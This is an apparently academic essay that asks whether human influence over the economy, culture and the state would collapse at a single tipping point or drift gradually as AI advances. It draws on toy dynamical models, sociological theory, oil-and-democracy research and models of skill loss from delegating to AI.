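The single-mode view requires that the economy, culture and the state share one slow mode, and that this mode loses its stability as AI advances. None of the works on AI makes both claims outright. Kulveit and colleagues allow the domains to decline at different rates, and Kasirzadeh writes of "multiple causal processes". Even Sahoo leaves open where the threshold lies for society's major systems, and suggests that it depends partly on how the loss of capacity is spread across layers of institutions.

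The domains probably have to be about equally fragile to share a mode. Suppose that k is still 0.1 in the toy model but AI weakens only the economy, while culture and the state would each recover at rate 1 on their own. One pattern still loses stability when the economy's own recovery rate falls to about 0.02. But culture and the state dip only a ninth as much as the economy in that pattern, so it is more accurately called an economic collapse with side effects.

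AI also has to weaken the domains enough to destabilize the shared pattern. With k = 0.1 and equally fragile domains, this happens only once r falls to 0.2. But r might level off at 0.3, perhaps because the law keeps requiring human judges or people keep preferring human performers. The domains would then still recover from shared dips, though slowly.

### People who learn and organise

The sociologist Renate Mayntz doubts that models of this kind can explain much about society. In *Modelos científicos, teoría sociológica y el problema macro-micro* (2002), an essay first published in German in 1991, she points out that physical models of self-organisation describe systems of very many parts whose behaviour follows fixed rules. She lists some social processes that come close, namely crowds, public opinion, political mobilisation, fashions, career choices and markets, in all of which large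 numbers of people influence each other without following a common plan.

Outside such cases, Mayntz thinks the models miss the central problem. People learn from what happened and behave differently the next time. Sometimes merely anticipating a result changes their behaviour, and she cites the upheaval in East Germany to show how hard this is to predict. More important, people organise. Governments, companies and unions step in when they dislike where events are heading, so uncoordinated behaviour alone produces very few large social changes. A trade union, for example, grows out of workers' willingness to act together but then works to increase that willingness, while the state passes laws that make joining more or less attractive.

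The objection is stronger against some parts of the single-mode view than others. Millions of firms deciding whether to automate a task look like a process that Mayntz would accept. But the links between domains, such as lobbying, regulation and redistribution, involve a fairly small number of powerful organisations that plan, bargain and watch each other, so the law of large numbers doesn't average out their actions.

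Haken and Weidlich do not seem to have published an answer to Mayntz, but a defender of synergetics could reply that the theory does not require assuming that people are like atoms. The mathematician Bertram Düring told the magazine Plus that "people are not particles," explaining that he models interactions between individuals to describe society as a whole. The idea that people create the structures that then shape them is also familiar in sociology, and Fuchs (2003) finds close parallels between self-organisation and Anthony Giddens's theory of social structure. The equations can also include interventions. For example, a government that reliably acts against losses of human influence makes r larger.

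Learning is harder to include because it changes the equations themselves. This is especially a problem near a threshold, where the shared mode moves most slowly. That slowness allows one variable to represent the whole system, but it also gives people the most time to notice what is happening and change the rules.

The defender's best reply is that Mayntz assumes the human influence that is in question. The governments and unions she describes can redirect events because people still have influence over them. If AI erodes that influence, human intervention weakens just when it is needed, and r falls too. But society still wouldn't behave like a laser, because companies and states that relied on AI would still plan, bargain and respond to one another, possibly faster than they do today. The organised behaviour that Mayntz says these models cannot handle would therefore remain, even if humans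 no longer directed it.

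## The case for many-dimensional drift

Mayntz doubts that equations from physics can describe people who learn and organise, and the sociologist Michael Mann doubts that society is a single system. If Mann is right, "society" is a loose name for many networks with different members and boundaries, and human influence is unlikely to decline in a single pattern across all of them.

### Networks that do not coincide

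*The Sources of Social Power* (Mann, 1986) separates four kinds of power: ideological, economic, military and political. Ideological, economic and political power correspond roughly to culture, the economy and the state. Mann treats military power as a fourth kind because armies keep their own organisation even where the state claims a monopoly on violence.

Mann starts from what people need: partners and children, food and goods, some account of what life means, protection from enemies, and a way of settling disputes without a fight. Each need brings them together with different people. Someone may raise children with one person, trade with hundreds and worship with whoever shares their beliefs. These networks don't have to cover the same people or territory, and Mann thinks they mostly don't. He concludes that humans are "social, but not societal", meaning that they need relationships but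 not a bounded society.

Mann writes that state, culture and economy "almost never coincide", and that because there is no whole, there are no subsystems or dimensions of it either (quoted in Healy 2012). This is awkward for any model that gives a society one variable per domain. A factory worker in Lyon votes in France, makes parts for a world market and watches videos from California and Seoul. If human influence fell in each of those networks, it would fall for three different populations, and it isn't obvious which society would be tipping.

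The list of networks also changes. Mann describes how people pursuing their own goals build new networks in the gaps between existing institutions, which he calls "interstitial emergence". His main example is the rise of the bourgeoisie. Town merchants linked up with landowners, tenant farmers and rich peasants, and treated the property of all these groups as goods for sale. This helped create two new networks, one bounded by a state's territory and the other far larger. A model with a fixed set of variables, fitted to feudal Europe, would have had no variable for either network.

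Mann does say, though, that production, belief, defence and justice all influence one another, and that the more firmly institutions tie them together, the more they converge towards one unitary society. But he thinks people keep acting beyond the limits of their institutions. In the *Preface to the new edition* (Mann, 2013) of his second volume, he describes the networks as overlapping, entwining and sometimes fusing. A collective mode requires strong enough links between the variables, not a society with clear boundaries. Mann's argument suggests that those links are uneven, but it doesn't show that they are weak.

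### A bridge hand at a poker table

In *Power Analysis and World Politics* (1979), the political scientist David Baldwin gives a more specific reason to expect weak links. He uses "power" broadly, for any case in which one actor gets another to do something it would not otherwise do. He argues that a claim about power means little until it specifies who is influencing whom, and over what.

Baldwin asks why supposedly strong countries so often fail to get their way. The United States had nuclear weapons and a huge army, and it still didn't achieve its goals in Vietnam. The usual explanation was that its leaders lacked skill or will. Baldwin dislikes this explanation because anyone who overestimated a country's power can use it to excuse the forecast. He thinks the analysts had misjudged the resources. Like a card player who "had a great bridge hand but happened to be playing poker", the loser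 had resources that were useful for one purpose and not for another.

Money lets people exchange one resource for another. The owner of an oil field can sell it and buy a factory. A government that can deter a nuclear attack has no comparable way to exchange that ability for, say, leadership of the Third World. Some resources are even liabilities in other settings. Baldwin points out that a candidate for mayor of New Haven who threatened voters with a nuclear strike would be sure to lose, and that having nuclear weapons makes it harder for a country to get one of its citizens elected UN Secretary-General.

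Baldwin is therefore critical of attempts to combine all the elements of a country's power into one number. Ray Cline, a former deputy director of the CIA, published a formula that summed a country's population, territory, economy and military strength and multiplied the total by a score for strategy and will. It gave the Soviet Union 67.5 units of power and the United States 35. Baldwin objects that such a number leaves out which government is trying to influence which other government, and to do what.

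Baldwin was writing about states, but his argument also applies to humans and machines. If influence in one domain converts poorly into influence in another, a loss in one domain should mostly stay there. Workers who can no longer threaten a strike have lost a way of influencing their employer, but their votes count for as much as before. In the three-domain model of the previous section, the coupling k would be close to zero, and it might be negative where strength in one domain is a handicap in another.

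Baldwin treats convertibility as a matter of degree and proposes low convertibility as a working assumption, to be revised in light of evidence. He supports it with foreign-policy cases such as Vietnam and the 1973 oil embargo, not with measurements. He also expects money and information to be among the more convertible resources, which is a problem for the drift view because AI companies are likely to have plenty of both. The feedback loop that Kulveit and colleagues fear, from automation to profit to lobbying, depends on money, the most convertible resource. Baldwin would reply that even money buys political influence much less reliably than it buys factories.

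### Tipping with many causes

Researchers who study sudden social change have similar doubts. In *Social tipping processes for sustainability*, Winkelmann, Donges and colleagues (2020) compare social tipping with climate tipping. They invited 25 experts from the climate and social sciences to a workshop in Cologne in June 2018, had them work out the differences in groups, and checked the results against the literature.

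Climate tipping and social tipping differ in their control parameters. For an ice sheet or an ocean current, local conditions can usually be translated into global mean temperature, which serves as a common driver. Winkelmann and colleagues find that social tipping can rarely be linked to a single driver. Laws, taxes, advertising, social pressure and changing tastes together shifted attitudes to smoking. The researchers conclude that we can't always expect to find one aggregate indicator with a well-defined threshold at which a social system tips.

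Unlike a melting ice sheet, a society can also change the process while it is under way. Winkelmann and colleagues note that actors can deliberately create new feedbacks that speed change up, slow it down or redirect it, even after a tipping point has passed. In the fold equation, this would mean adding a new term while x is already falling, and x might then stop at a level nobody could have calculated beforehand. Winkelmann and colleagues suggest that the same event in ten similar societies could have ten different outcomes. The reply to Mayntz also applies here, because people need some remaining influence to create a new feedback.

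But a system with many drivers can still have a single order parameter. Suppose that m in the fold equation equals 1 − a − b, where a is automation and b is the concentration of media ownership. The system reaches the threshold, m = 0, when a = 0.5 and b = 0.5, or when a = 0.9 and b = 0.1, so neither driver has a critical value of its own. The state still has one slow variable, and its recovery rate still falls as 2√m. The finding about control parameters is therefore evidence that it is hard to predict when a society will tip, but much weaker evidence that the society lacks a collective mode. The finding may not hold for AI, because rising AI capability is a plausible common driver and the decline in smoking had no comparable one.

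The framework also keeps much of the tipping picture. By its definition, a social system near a critical condition has low stability, so a small disturbance can set off a large change. People may still have time to move the system back to safety, and a better understanding of critical states might yield early warning signals in specific situations. But such states are hard to recognise, as the framework's own example shows. In autumn 2018, roughly 5% of Germans named the environment as an important problem. A year later, after the FridaysForFuture school strikes, 40–60% did. Even so, Winkelmann and colleagues thought people could probably judge only in hindsight whether German politics had been near a tipping point.

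The mathematics can be fairly conventional for a single behaviour. Winkelmann and colleagues cite experiments by Centola and others in which the size of a committed minority may be enough to explain when a social convention tips. Four of the framework's researchers also modelled how people decide whether to join a protest or adopt a habit. In *A network-based microfoundation of Granovetter's threshold model for social tipping* (Wiedermann, Smith and colleagues, 2019), some people are certain to act, some never will, and the rest join once a large enough fraction of their contacts have. In one set of simulations, 56% of the population was open to acting, and the undecided among them joined once more than a fifth of their contacts had. When fewer than about 5% of the population were certain to act, hardly anyone followed them. Above that level, nearly everybody who was open to acting did. Wiedermann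 and colleagues find saddle-node bifurcations in this model and the accompanying hysteresis, so undoing the cause doesn't simply undo the effect.

Each such threshold belongs to one behaviour, and a society has thousands of behaviours. If human influence consisted of a hundred equally important practices, such as doctors making diagnoses themselves or editors choosing the front page, and these tipped at evenly spaced levels of AI capability, total influence would fall one percentage point at a time. The decline would look smooth. Each step would be a small tipping point, but no collective mode would lose stability, so this would also be many-dimensional drift.

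### A decline with no threshold

Drift is simpler still when the individual practices have no thresholds. The first section used dx/dt = m − x to show this. A slightly more general version makes it possible to put years on the process:

dx/dt = −r(x − target)

As before, x is human influence in one area and r is its recovery rate. The target is the level of influence that current technology and incentives would support if they stopped changing. Firms, voters and officials take time to adjust, so x moves towards the target gradually.

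Let r be 1 a year, and let the target fall steadily from 0.9 to 0.1 over 20 years, which is 0.04 a year. Starting from x = 0.9, the solution is

x = target + 0.04(1 − e^(−t))

where t is the time in years. Within a few years, influence settles into following the target from about 0.04 above it.

| Year | Target | Influence, x | Time for a small disturbance to shrink to about 37% |
|---|---|---|---|
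| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1 year |
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 1 year |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 1 year |
| 15 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 1 year |
| 20 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 1 year |
| 25 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1 year |

By year 20, about 84% of the original influence is gone, and the value in the last column hasn't changed. If a scandal or a strike pushes x 0.1 off its path in year 18, the deviation shrinks to 0.037 a year later, exactly as it would have in year 1, but the path the area returns to keeps going down.

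Areas with slower institutions lag further behind the target. With r = 0.2, a disturbance takes five years to shrink to 37% of its initial size, and influence in year 20 is still at 0.30, about twice as high as in the faster area. Both areas have the same target of 0.1, and ten years after it stops falling, influence in the slow area is down to 0.13. Courts or universities might therefore seem to resist AI for a decade or more even though their position had already become unsustainable.

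When applied separately to the economy, culture and the state, the model requires only that the incentives Kulveit and colleagues describe keep operating, one task at a time. It does not require feedback between domains or a critical level of AI capability.

The model assumes that the target depends only on outside conditions. That may be wrong, since people with influence use it to protect their position. Suppose the target equals a + f·x, where f measures how strongly influence supports itself. The recovery rate is then r(1 − f). With r = 1, it is 0.5 at f = 0.5, 0.1 at f = 0.9, and zero at f = 1. If f is constant and below 1, the drift account still holds, but everything recovers more slowly. If AI makes f grow, a bifurcation becomes possible. Nobody has measured f for any domain. Where influence in one domain supports influence in another, this effect becomes the coupling that the single-mode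 view depends on.

### Losing the way back

As written, the drift model is too optimistic because it makes the decline reversible. If a law banned AI from the tasks it had taken over and the target returned to 0.9, influence would follow within a few years. But during the decline, newspapers lay off reporters, ministries stop training analysts, and unions that no longer win anything lose their members. A ban on AI would not by itself bring back the reporters, analysts or union members.

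A small addition to the model captures this. Let capacity be the highest level of influence that existing skills and institutions could support. It starts at 0.9, decays when people don't use it, and never grows back:

d(capacity)/dt = −0.1(capacity − x)

Influence moves towards the target or capacity, whichever is lower, at a rate of 1 a year. The table shows what happens if the target falls as before and then jumps back to 0.9.

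| Year in which the target returns to 0.9 | Influence at that time | Capacity at that time | Level at which influence settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.74 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| 10 | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| 20 | 0.14 | 0.48 | 0.45 |

A society that waits 20 years to reverse the decline gets back only half of what it had, even though no bifurcation has occurred. Each year of delay slightly reduces how much it can recover, whereas with a fold, recovery would drop from everything to nothing at one critical year. The recovery rate of influence stays at 1 a year throughout the decline. Capacity never recovers from a loss, but that is true from the first day, as it is in Sahoo's equation, so there is no gradual slowing to detect.

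The assumption that capacity never grows back is extreme. People relearn lost skills and found new institutions, and if they did so at even a modest pace, the loss would last for decades rather than forever. Whether rebuilding is slow or impossible probably depends on whether anyone who remembers the work is still alive to teach it, and whether someone will pay for the years when the new workers are worse at it than the machines.

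Either way, a lasting loss would be poor evidence for a tipping point.

### When no domain needs people

A defender of the single mode can accept most of this as an account of the past but deny that it is much of a guide to the future. Mann's networks and Baldwin's separate kinds of power all developed when every domain needed people. Merchants, priests, soldiers and officials each had something that others couldn't do without, so each group could keep its own power. If AI removes the need for people in every domain at once, these kinds of power might not stay separate. Neither Mann nor Baldwin considers this possibility, but the work of both can be used to argue for it.

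Baldwin measures dependence on a relationship by how much harm losing it would do. A country depends on imported oil if going without would hurt it, even if the oil is cheap, and a smoker who can quit at any time isn't addicted. Kulveit and colleagues describe an implicit influence that people have because they are needed in this sense. One technology could remove that need in many places during the same few years.

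Mann traces much of the separateness to the division of labour. The people who run production, belief, war and government each gain some control over their own means of power, then develop it in their own direction. If AI systems do the specialised work, those human specialists lose their independent base. If banks, ministries and broadcasters also all rent their systems from the same two or three companies, a decision by one supplier could affect every domain on the same day.

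The reply succeeds against a simple appeal to the past, because loose connections between the domains in 1760 or 1979 are weak evidence about a society in which none of them needs human labour. But it doesn't establish a collective mode. AI could lower the targets of three uncoupled domains together, and human influence would then fall in perfect step across them, but a shock to one domain would still leave the other two unchanged. A single mode would also require the loss in each domain to deepen the losses in the others.

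Shared suppliers might do that, but the effect would depend on how concentrated the AI industry is, not on how capable its products are. "At once" is also doubtful, because a company can replace a call centre in months, while replacing a jury would take new laws and perhaps a new constitution. Mann's networks also don't have to merge just because people no longer run them. Rival firms, states and churches could each use their own AI systems for their own purposes, and keep pursuing different aims long after humans had lost influence over all of them.

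## How strongly economy, culture and state would have to be coupled

A rescaled version of the three-domain model shows how strongly the domains would have to be coupled for human influence to have a collective mode. Research on oil-rich states gives a rough idea of how strong one of these links has been in practice.

### Four cases

As before, u₁, u₂ and u₃ are the deviations of human influence from equilibrium in the economy, culture and the state. If we choose the unit of time so that each domain recovers at rate 1 when left alone, the equation for the economy is

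du₁/dt = −u₁ + c(u₂ + u₃)

and the other two have the same form. The coupling strength c is k/r in the earlier notation, so it compares the pull of one domain on another with the speed at which a domain repairs itself. In the earlier table, k stayed at 0.1 while r fell from 1 to 0.2. This means that c rose from 0.1 to 0.5, although the links themselves never changed.

If influence in culture and the state both stayed one point below normal, influence in the economy would settle 2c points below normal.

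In these units, the shared dip, or common mode, recovers at the rate 1 − 2c, and differences between the domains fade at the rate 1 + c. These differences have two independent patterns, for example a gain in the economy with an equal loss in the state, and a gain in culture with a loss half as large in each of the other two domains. Any disturbance is a mixture of the common mode and these two patterns.

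All the values in this table are illustrative:

| Case | Recovery rates | Slowest pattern |
|---|---|---|
| c = 0.45 | 0.1, 1.45, 1.45 | all three domains together |
| c = 0.05 | 0.9, 1.05, 1.05 | all three together, by a small margin |
| c = −0.3 | 0.7, 0.7, 1.6 | some domains gain what others lose |
| c = 0.02, and one domain recovers at only 0.1 by itself | 0.099, 0.98, 1.02 | the slow domain, almost alone |

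At c = 0.45, differences between the domains fade 14.5 times as fast as a shared loss, so one number soon describes the whole system. The common mode loses stability at c = 0.5, which is so close that an estimate of 0.45 with an error of 0.1 either way would be consistent with both a stable society and one already past its threshold.

At c = 0.05 there is no timescale gap, because a shared loss and a difference between domains fade at nearly the same speed. No variable is slow enough for the others to follow.

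The contrasts fade twice as fast as the common mode at a coupling of c = 0.2, five times as fast at about 0.36, and ten times as fast at about 0.43. If the standard is a tenfold difference in decay rate, human influence has a single order parameter only when the coupling is within about 15% of the value at which the system becomes unstable.

The case c = −0.3 is the earlier one of working checks and balances, in which a shared loss is the quickest to disappear.

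In the last case, the order parameter describes only the slow domain. When that domain is down by 1 in the slowest-recovering pattern, the other two are each down by only about 0.02. An analyst who looked only at recovery rates might mistake this for an order parameter for society, because there is a clear timescale gap, with the slowest rate about a tenth of the next one.

### One-way links and cascades

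The model assumes that any two domains affect each other equally. Suppose instead that there are only two domains, and the economy affects the state with strength a while the state affects the economy with strength b. The recovery rates are then 1 − √(ab) and 1 + √(ab), so they depend only on the product ab. If a is 0.9 and b is 0.05, the slower rate is still 0.79. If b is zero, both rates are 1 however large a is.

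A strong one-way link can still do a lot of damage. With a = 3 and b = 0, a loss of 1 in the economy causes a larger loss in the state, which peaks at 1.1 and then fades. The system remains stable and has no collective mode. Evidence that economic power can harm democracy is therefore not enough to support the single-mode view, which also requires the damage to feed back into the economy.

Checks and balances often involve links of opposite sign. Layoffs might make voters more active, and active voters might then win laws that protect workers. Then ab is negative, and a disturbance oscillates between the two domains as it decays at rate 1, so this kind of coupling never brings the system closer to a threshold.

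Weak links can still spread a collapse if the domains have thresholds of their own. Hastings, Petrovskii and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping points in complex ecological systems*, describe how parts of a system can respond to the same outside change at different times and trigger one another in a tipping cascade. For example, suppose influence over the state follows the fold equation dx/dt = m − x² with m = 0.04, and a collapse of human influence in the economy lowers m by 0.05. Then m becomes −0.01, the equilibrium disappears, and the state tips too. The critical value c = 0.5 applies to small disturbances around a shared equilibrium, so a society could lose influence in every domain at a much weaker coupling, although it would do so one domain at a time.

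### What oil revenue has done to governments

Kulveit and colleagues argue that a state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to represent its citizens. No such state exists yet, but governments funded mainly by oil revenue resemble it. If the link from the economy to the state is strong, these governments should be less democratic than otherwise similar governments without oil.

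Most studies have found that countries rich in oil or other minerals are less democratic. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, objected that lasting differences between countries, which the data don't record, could explain the pattern. They gathered data back to 1800 and looked at how each country changed over time. Of 53 countries that relied on oil or other minerals, only eight tended to become less democratic as their resource wealth rose. Nineteen tended to become more democratic, and the other 26 had no clear pattern. Their regressions on up to 163 countries also gave no support for the claim that resource wealth makes countries less democratic.

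Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The big oil change*, reanalysed the same data and concluded that the relationship had changed. Until the 1970s, a handful of foreign companies took most of the profit from oil in developing countries. Governments then renegotiated the contracts or seized the companies' assets, and by one estimate the governments' share of oil profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974. From 1940 to 1980, countries became democratic at a rate of about 1.7% a year whether or not they produced much oil. From 1981 to 2002, the rate was 3.70% for countries without much oil, 1.56% for oil producers, and 0.74% for producers with more than $500 of oil income per person.

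Andersen and Ross also fault the country-by-country comparison for having no control group. Oil states became somewhat more democratic after the mid-1970s, but other states democratized much more in the same years, so the oil states' gains alone are not evidence against a resource curse.

Oil started to obstruct democracy when governments got hold of the money, decades after some of the wells had opened. By analogy, AI's effect on the state may depend less on how much work AI does than on who collects the profits. Andersen and Ross suspect that oil-rich autocracies passed "a critical threshold" in the 1970s, after which they could withstand the democratic wave of the following decades, but they say they can't prove it.

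Their regressions also contain a number that can serve as a recovery rate, although they don't use it this way. Each year, a country's democracy score closes about 8.7% of the gap to the level the regression predicts. At that pace, a deviation takes about 11 years to shrink to 37% of its original size. If influence in the economy or culture recovers within a year or two, the state might be the slow domain, as in the last row of the table.

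The strength of the coupling is harder to estimate. Andersen and Ross estimate that a rise of $2,618 in oil income per person, one standard deviation, lowers a country's democracy score over five years by 1 point out of 100 if the relationship changed in 1980, or by 4.7 points if it changed in 1984. Their accepted manuscript gives smaller long-run effects, 0.6 and 2.9 points, which looks like a mistake. About 60% of any deviation in the score carries over from one five-year period to the next, so the effects of a lasting rise in oil income should accumulate to about 2.5 and 12 points.

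Suppose, arbitrarily, that 30 points on the democracy scale count as one unit of influence over the state, and one standard deviation of oil income as one unit in the economy. The link from the economy to the state then has a strength between 0.08 and 0.4, and the whole difference comes from moving the date of the change by four years. If all the other links were equally strong, society would have practically no collective mode at 0.08 and would nearly have one at 0.4.

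Another problem is that both estimates depend on the choice of units. Counting 60 points as one unit would halve them. The product ab doesn't depend on the unit chosen for the state, because doubling that unit halves a and doubles b. But calculating ab requires measuring how strongly the state affects the economy in return.

### Whether taxes make governments listen

Prichard, Salardi and Segal (2014) point out in *Taxation, Non-Tax Revenue and Democracy* that the theory concerns where a government's money comes from, whereas most studies use the value of the oil a country produces as a stand-in. Haber and Menaldo measured governments' reliance on resource revenue, but only for 18 countries. Prichard and colleagues used a new dataset that separates ordinary taxes from other revenue, most of which comes from natural resources. They tried several statistical methods because each has known flaws.

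More non-tax revenue consistently went with less democracy, and governments that got most of their income this way were far less likely to be democratic. Higher tax revenue sometimes went with more democracy and sometimes had no clear effect. Prichard and colleagues attribute this to taxation having a more complex relationship with democracy.

Oil money could weaken democracy by letting rulers buy support and pay for repression, and by freeing them from having to bargain with taxpayers. The argument about AI relies on the second effect, because implicit influence depends on that bargaining. The results for taxes are mixed, so the second effect has weaker support than the first, although they don't refute it. A government rich from AI might still become less responsive, but mainly because it could buy support and pay for repression.

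The link also seems to run the other way. *Constraints on the executive and tax revenues in the long run* (Savoia, Sen and Tagem, 2022) compares tax revenue with the power of courts and parliaments to restrain the government in 31 countries, mostly in Europe and the Americas, from 1800 to 2012. The two are cointegrated, meaning they can drift apart for a while but tend to return to a stable relationship. The evidence was strongest for direct taxes, such as income tax, and there was no such relationship for taxes on trade.

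A shared slow mode would produce cointegration, because differences between the variables fade while their common movement persists. But cointegration also appears when one variable wanders and the other follows it. Savoia and colleagues found that causation ran mostly from constraints on the government, such as strong parliaments and courts, to taxation. Taxation also had some effect on these constraints, which is the direction Kulveit and colleagues need, but that effect looks weaker.

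All these effects also vary with the setting. Ahmadov (2013), in *Oil, Democracy, and Context*, combined earlier studies and found a negative association between oil and democracy that was large enough to matter but differed considerably between regions and institutions. Schmoll and Swenson, in *Explaining Heterogeneity in the Political Resource Curse*, see substantial evidence that large oil wealth stabilises authoritarian rule, but say that researchers still disagree about whether the curse exists.

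Andersen and Ross note that, according to other studies, oil keeps autocracies from becoming democratic but has no effect, on average, on countries that are already democracies. This suggests that established democratic institutions can survive a large source of unearned revenue, which is fairly good news for anyone worried about AI in today's democracies. But the comparison may be too comforting, because Norway, despite its oil, still needs Norwegians to teach, nurse, build and serve in the army, and advanced AI could remove much of that need too.

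### AI money in American politics

The United States offered a more direct case in 2025. In May, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a provision that would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. Several large technology companies and investors favoured the provision, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove it. In August, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a political committee with more than $100 million in initial commitments, to support candidates who wanted lighter and more uniform AI rules and oppose those who wanted stricter ones. Its first announced target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored an AI safety bill and was running for Congress.

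Money that people had made or hoped to make from AI went into elections that would help decide how governments regulate it, which is a clear link from economic to political influence. If the spending leads to weaker rules, and those rules raise profits, the loop that Kulveit and colleagues describe is complete.

But the sums show only how much the donors were willing to spend, and the Senate vote shows that rich industries can lose badly. To estimate c, one would need to know how much the spending changed policy and how much the new policy then changed human influence in the economy. The donors were also human, so the money in 2025 shifted influence from some people to others. That could make a later loss of human influence as a whole easier, but it isn't the same thing.

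### Following a shock from one domain to another

The measurement that would decide the matter is how a shock to human influence in one domain spreads to the other two, and how fast it fades. Suppose that influence in one domain suddenly falls by 1 while the others start at equilibrium. In the same illustrative cases as before, the remaining losses after three units of time are:

| Case | Loss left in the domain that took the shock | Loss in each of the others |
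|---|---|---|
| c = 0.45 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| c = 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| c = −0.3 | 0.08 | −0.04 (a gain) |
| c = 0.02, shock to the slow domain | 0.74 | 0.02 |

With strong coupling, the loss spreads until it affects all three domains about equally, then fades slowly in all of them. A single order parameter requires both the spread and the persistence, because a strong one-way link can spread a loss that soon disappears, and a slow domain can keep a loss that never reaches the others.

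A usable shock has to affect only one domain, which rules out a general advance in AI, but a local event might work. For example, the main employer in one town might replace most of its office staff with AI within a year, while a similar employer in a similar town doesn't. Researchers could compare how much bargaining power workers have in the two towns, how often the council acts on residents' requests, and how much of the local news comes from residents. They would need the second town because AI is changing both towns. Without that comparison, the study would repeat the mistake that Andersen and Ross found in the country-by-country work on oil.

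One such study would cover only the links that start in the economy. There are six links among the three domains, counting each direction separately. Researchers would therefore also need shocks to the state, such as a court ruling that strips a council of its powers, and shocks to culture, such as the closure of the only newspaper. The research on oil and taxes bears only on the two links between the economy and the state, not on the four that involve culture.

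The follow-up would have to be long. If political institutions recover at 8.7% a year, almost two thirds of a disturbance remains after five years. When Andersen and Ross allowed five years instead of one for oil income to affect democracy, the estimated effect grew almost fivefold, so a study that stopped after a year or two would miss most of the spread. But AI would keep improving during a longer study, and the coupling might change before the study ended.

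The coupling within a whole country could also be considerably stronger than a comparison of towns would detect. A town that loses its main employer still has national elections, national newspapers and a welfare system that the shock didn't touch, and all of these help it recover. Shocks big enough to disturb a whole country's economy, such as a banking crisis, usually hit its politics and media directly as well, which makes the coupling hard to isolate.

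## What mathematical models of AI delegation show

Nobody has followed a shock to human influence through all three domains, but in 2026 three groups published narrower models of how delegating tasks to AI affects people's skills. All three models include a feedback loop. In the two simpler ones, people who delegate get less practice and become worse at the task, which makes delegating seem even more appealing.

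### The loop in equations

*The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) describes a population with two numbers, human capability (H) and the share of tasks that people delegate (D), each between 0 and 1.

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

dD/dt = γ(K − H)(1 − D)D + δD²(1 − D)

In the first equation, skill changes by learning minus forgetting. People learn at a rate set by α and forget at a rate set by β. They learn only from the tasks they still do themselves, and they need some skill to build on, though a small constant, ε = 0.01, lets them relearn from nothing. In the second equation, delegation grows when the AI's capability, K, which is the control parameter, exceeds people's own, and δ adds social pressure to do what others do.

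Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, use a similar pair. With θ for skill, p for delegation and a for the AI's skill, it is

dθ/dt = θ(1 − θ)[(1 − p)(1 − θ) − Δpθ]

dp/dt = κp(1 − p)[(1 − θ)² − (1 − a)²]

The two squared terms measure how badly the human and the AI do the task, so people delegate more whenever the AI does better than the human. Δ is the strength of forgetting, and κ is how quickly people adjust their reliance.

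Suppose first that a school or an employer fixes p. Only the skill equation is left, and skill settles at (1 − p)/(1 − p + Δp) wherever it started. With Δ = 2, skill settles at 0.82 if people delegate 10% of their tasks, 0.54 at 30% and 0.33 at 50%. Skill declines without a threshold as delegation rises, and lowering p restores it.

If people choose p themselves, the two stable states are full skill with no delegation and no skill with full delegation. A saddle, which is an equilibrium that attracts in some directions and repels in others, lies between them at θ = a and p = (1 − a)/(1 − a + Δa). The paths that lead into the saddle form a curve across the whole range of skill. Anyone who starts above this curve, with more delegation, ends up dependent, and anyone who starts below it ends up fully skilled. Huang and Vishnoi prove this for their equations. If people also learn something from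 reading the AI's answers, skill in the low state rises above zero, but the state still exists.

The forgetting and the AI are the same in both versions, so the threshold comes entirely from letting delegation respond to skill. In the drift model, f represented this effect, by which influence helped to support itself. A court legally required to leave a fixed share of cases to human judges resembles the first version, while a firm that reviews its use of AI every quarter resembles the second.

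Simulations by Park and colleagues give a compatible result. With K at 0.9, requiring people to do 20% of their tasks without AI nearly doubled their final capability, from 0.16 to 0.31.

### Losing a stable state, or starting on the wrong side

The equations of Park and colleagues also have two stable states, an autonomous one (H = 1, D = 0) and a dependent one (H = 0, D = 1). Near the autonomous state, capability recovers at the rate α(1 + ε) and delegation at the rate γ(1 − K), so only the second depends on how good the AI is. With their baseline values (α = 0.05, β = 0.03, γ = δ = 0.5), the equations give:

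| K | Recovery rate of capability | Recovery rate of delegation | Position of the saddle (H, D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.78, 0.28 |
| 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.075 | 0.94, 0.09 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.98, 0.03 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0 | 1, 0 |

Delegation's recovery rate falls to zero at K = 1, where the saddle merges with the autonomous state in a transcritical bifurcation and the autonomous state stops being stable. Just below K = 1, the slaving principle holds, so capability follows delegation, and a 10-point rise in delegation lowers capability by about 6 points. This small system therefore has an order parameter, but only in a narrow range of K. Below K = 0.9, capability is the slower of the two variables. Delegation becomes ten times slower than capability only when K reaches about 0.99.

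Park and colleagues emphasise a much lower threshold, at about 0.85. It comes from simulating 100 people whose skills and habits also vary at random. After 200 steps, average capability was above 0.80 for K below 0.80, but only 0.59 at K = 0.85, 0.16 at 0.90 and 0.05 at 0.95. With the other parameter values tested, capability still fell most steeply at a K between about 0.82 and 0.92.

Park and colleagues explain that random variation pushes people past the saddle before the bifurcation. This is plausible because the table shows the saddle already close to the autonomous state at K = 0.85. But the starting point probably matters just as much. The simulated people begin with capability of about 0.8 and delegation of about 0.1, so at K = 0.85 the AI is better than most of them from the first step. Without randomness, the equations also lead from that starting point to full dependence at K =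 0.85, and even at 0.8, but a population that began fully skilled and delegated almost nothing would be stable at K = 0.85. The numbers don't transfer exactly to the simulation, because the printed equations lack its setting for how many kinds of task the AI can do.

Huang and Vishnoi's model shows the same distinction more clearly. They prove that better AI lowers the dividing curve, and that for every starting point there is some level of AI skill at which the curve passes through it. For example, with Δ = 2, someone with a skill of 0.5 who delegates 30% of their tasks ends up fully skilled if the AI's skill is also 0.5, because the curve at that skill level is at 33%. If the AI's skill is 0.8, the curve there is at 11% or lower, and the same person ends up dependent. The fully skilled state is stable in both cases, but its basin, the set of starting points that lead to it, is smaller when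 the AI is better.

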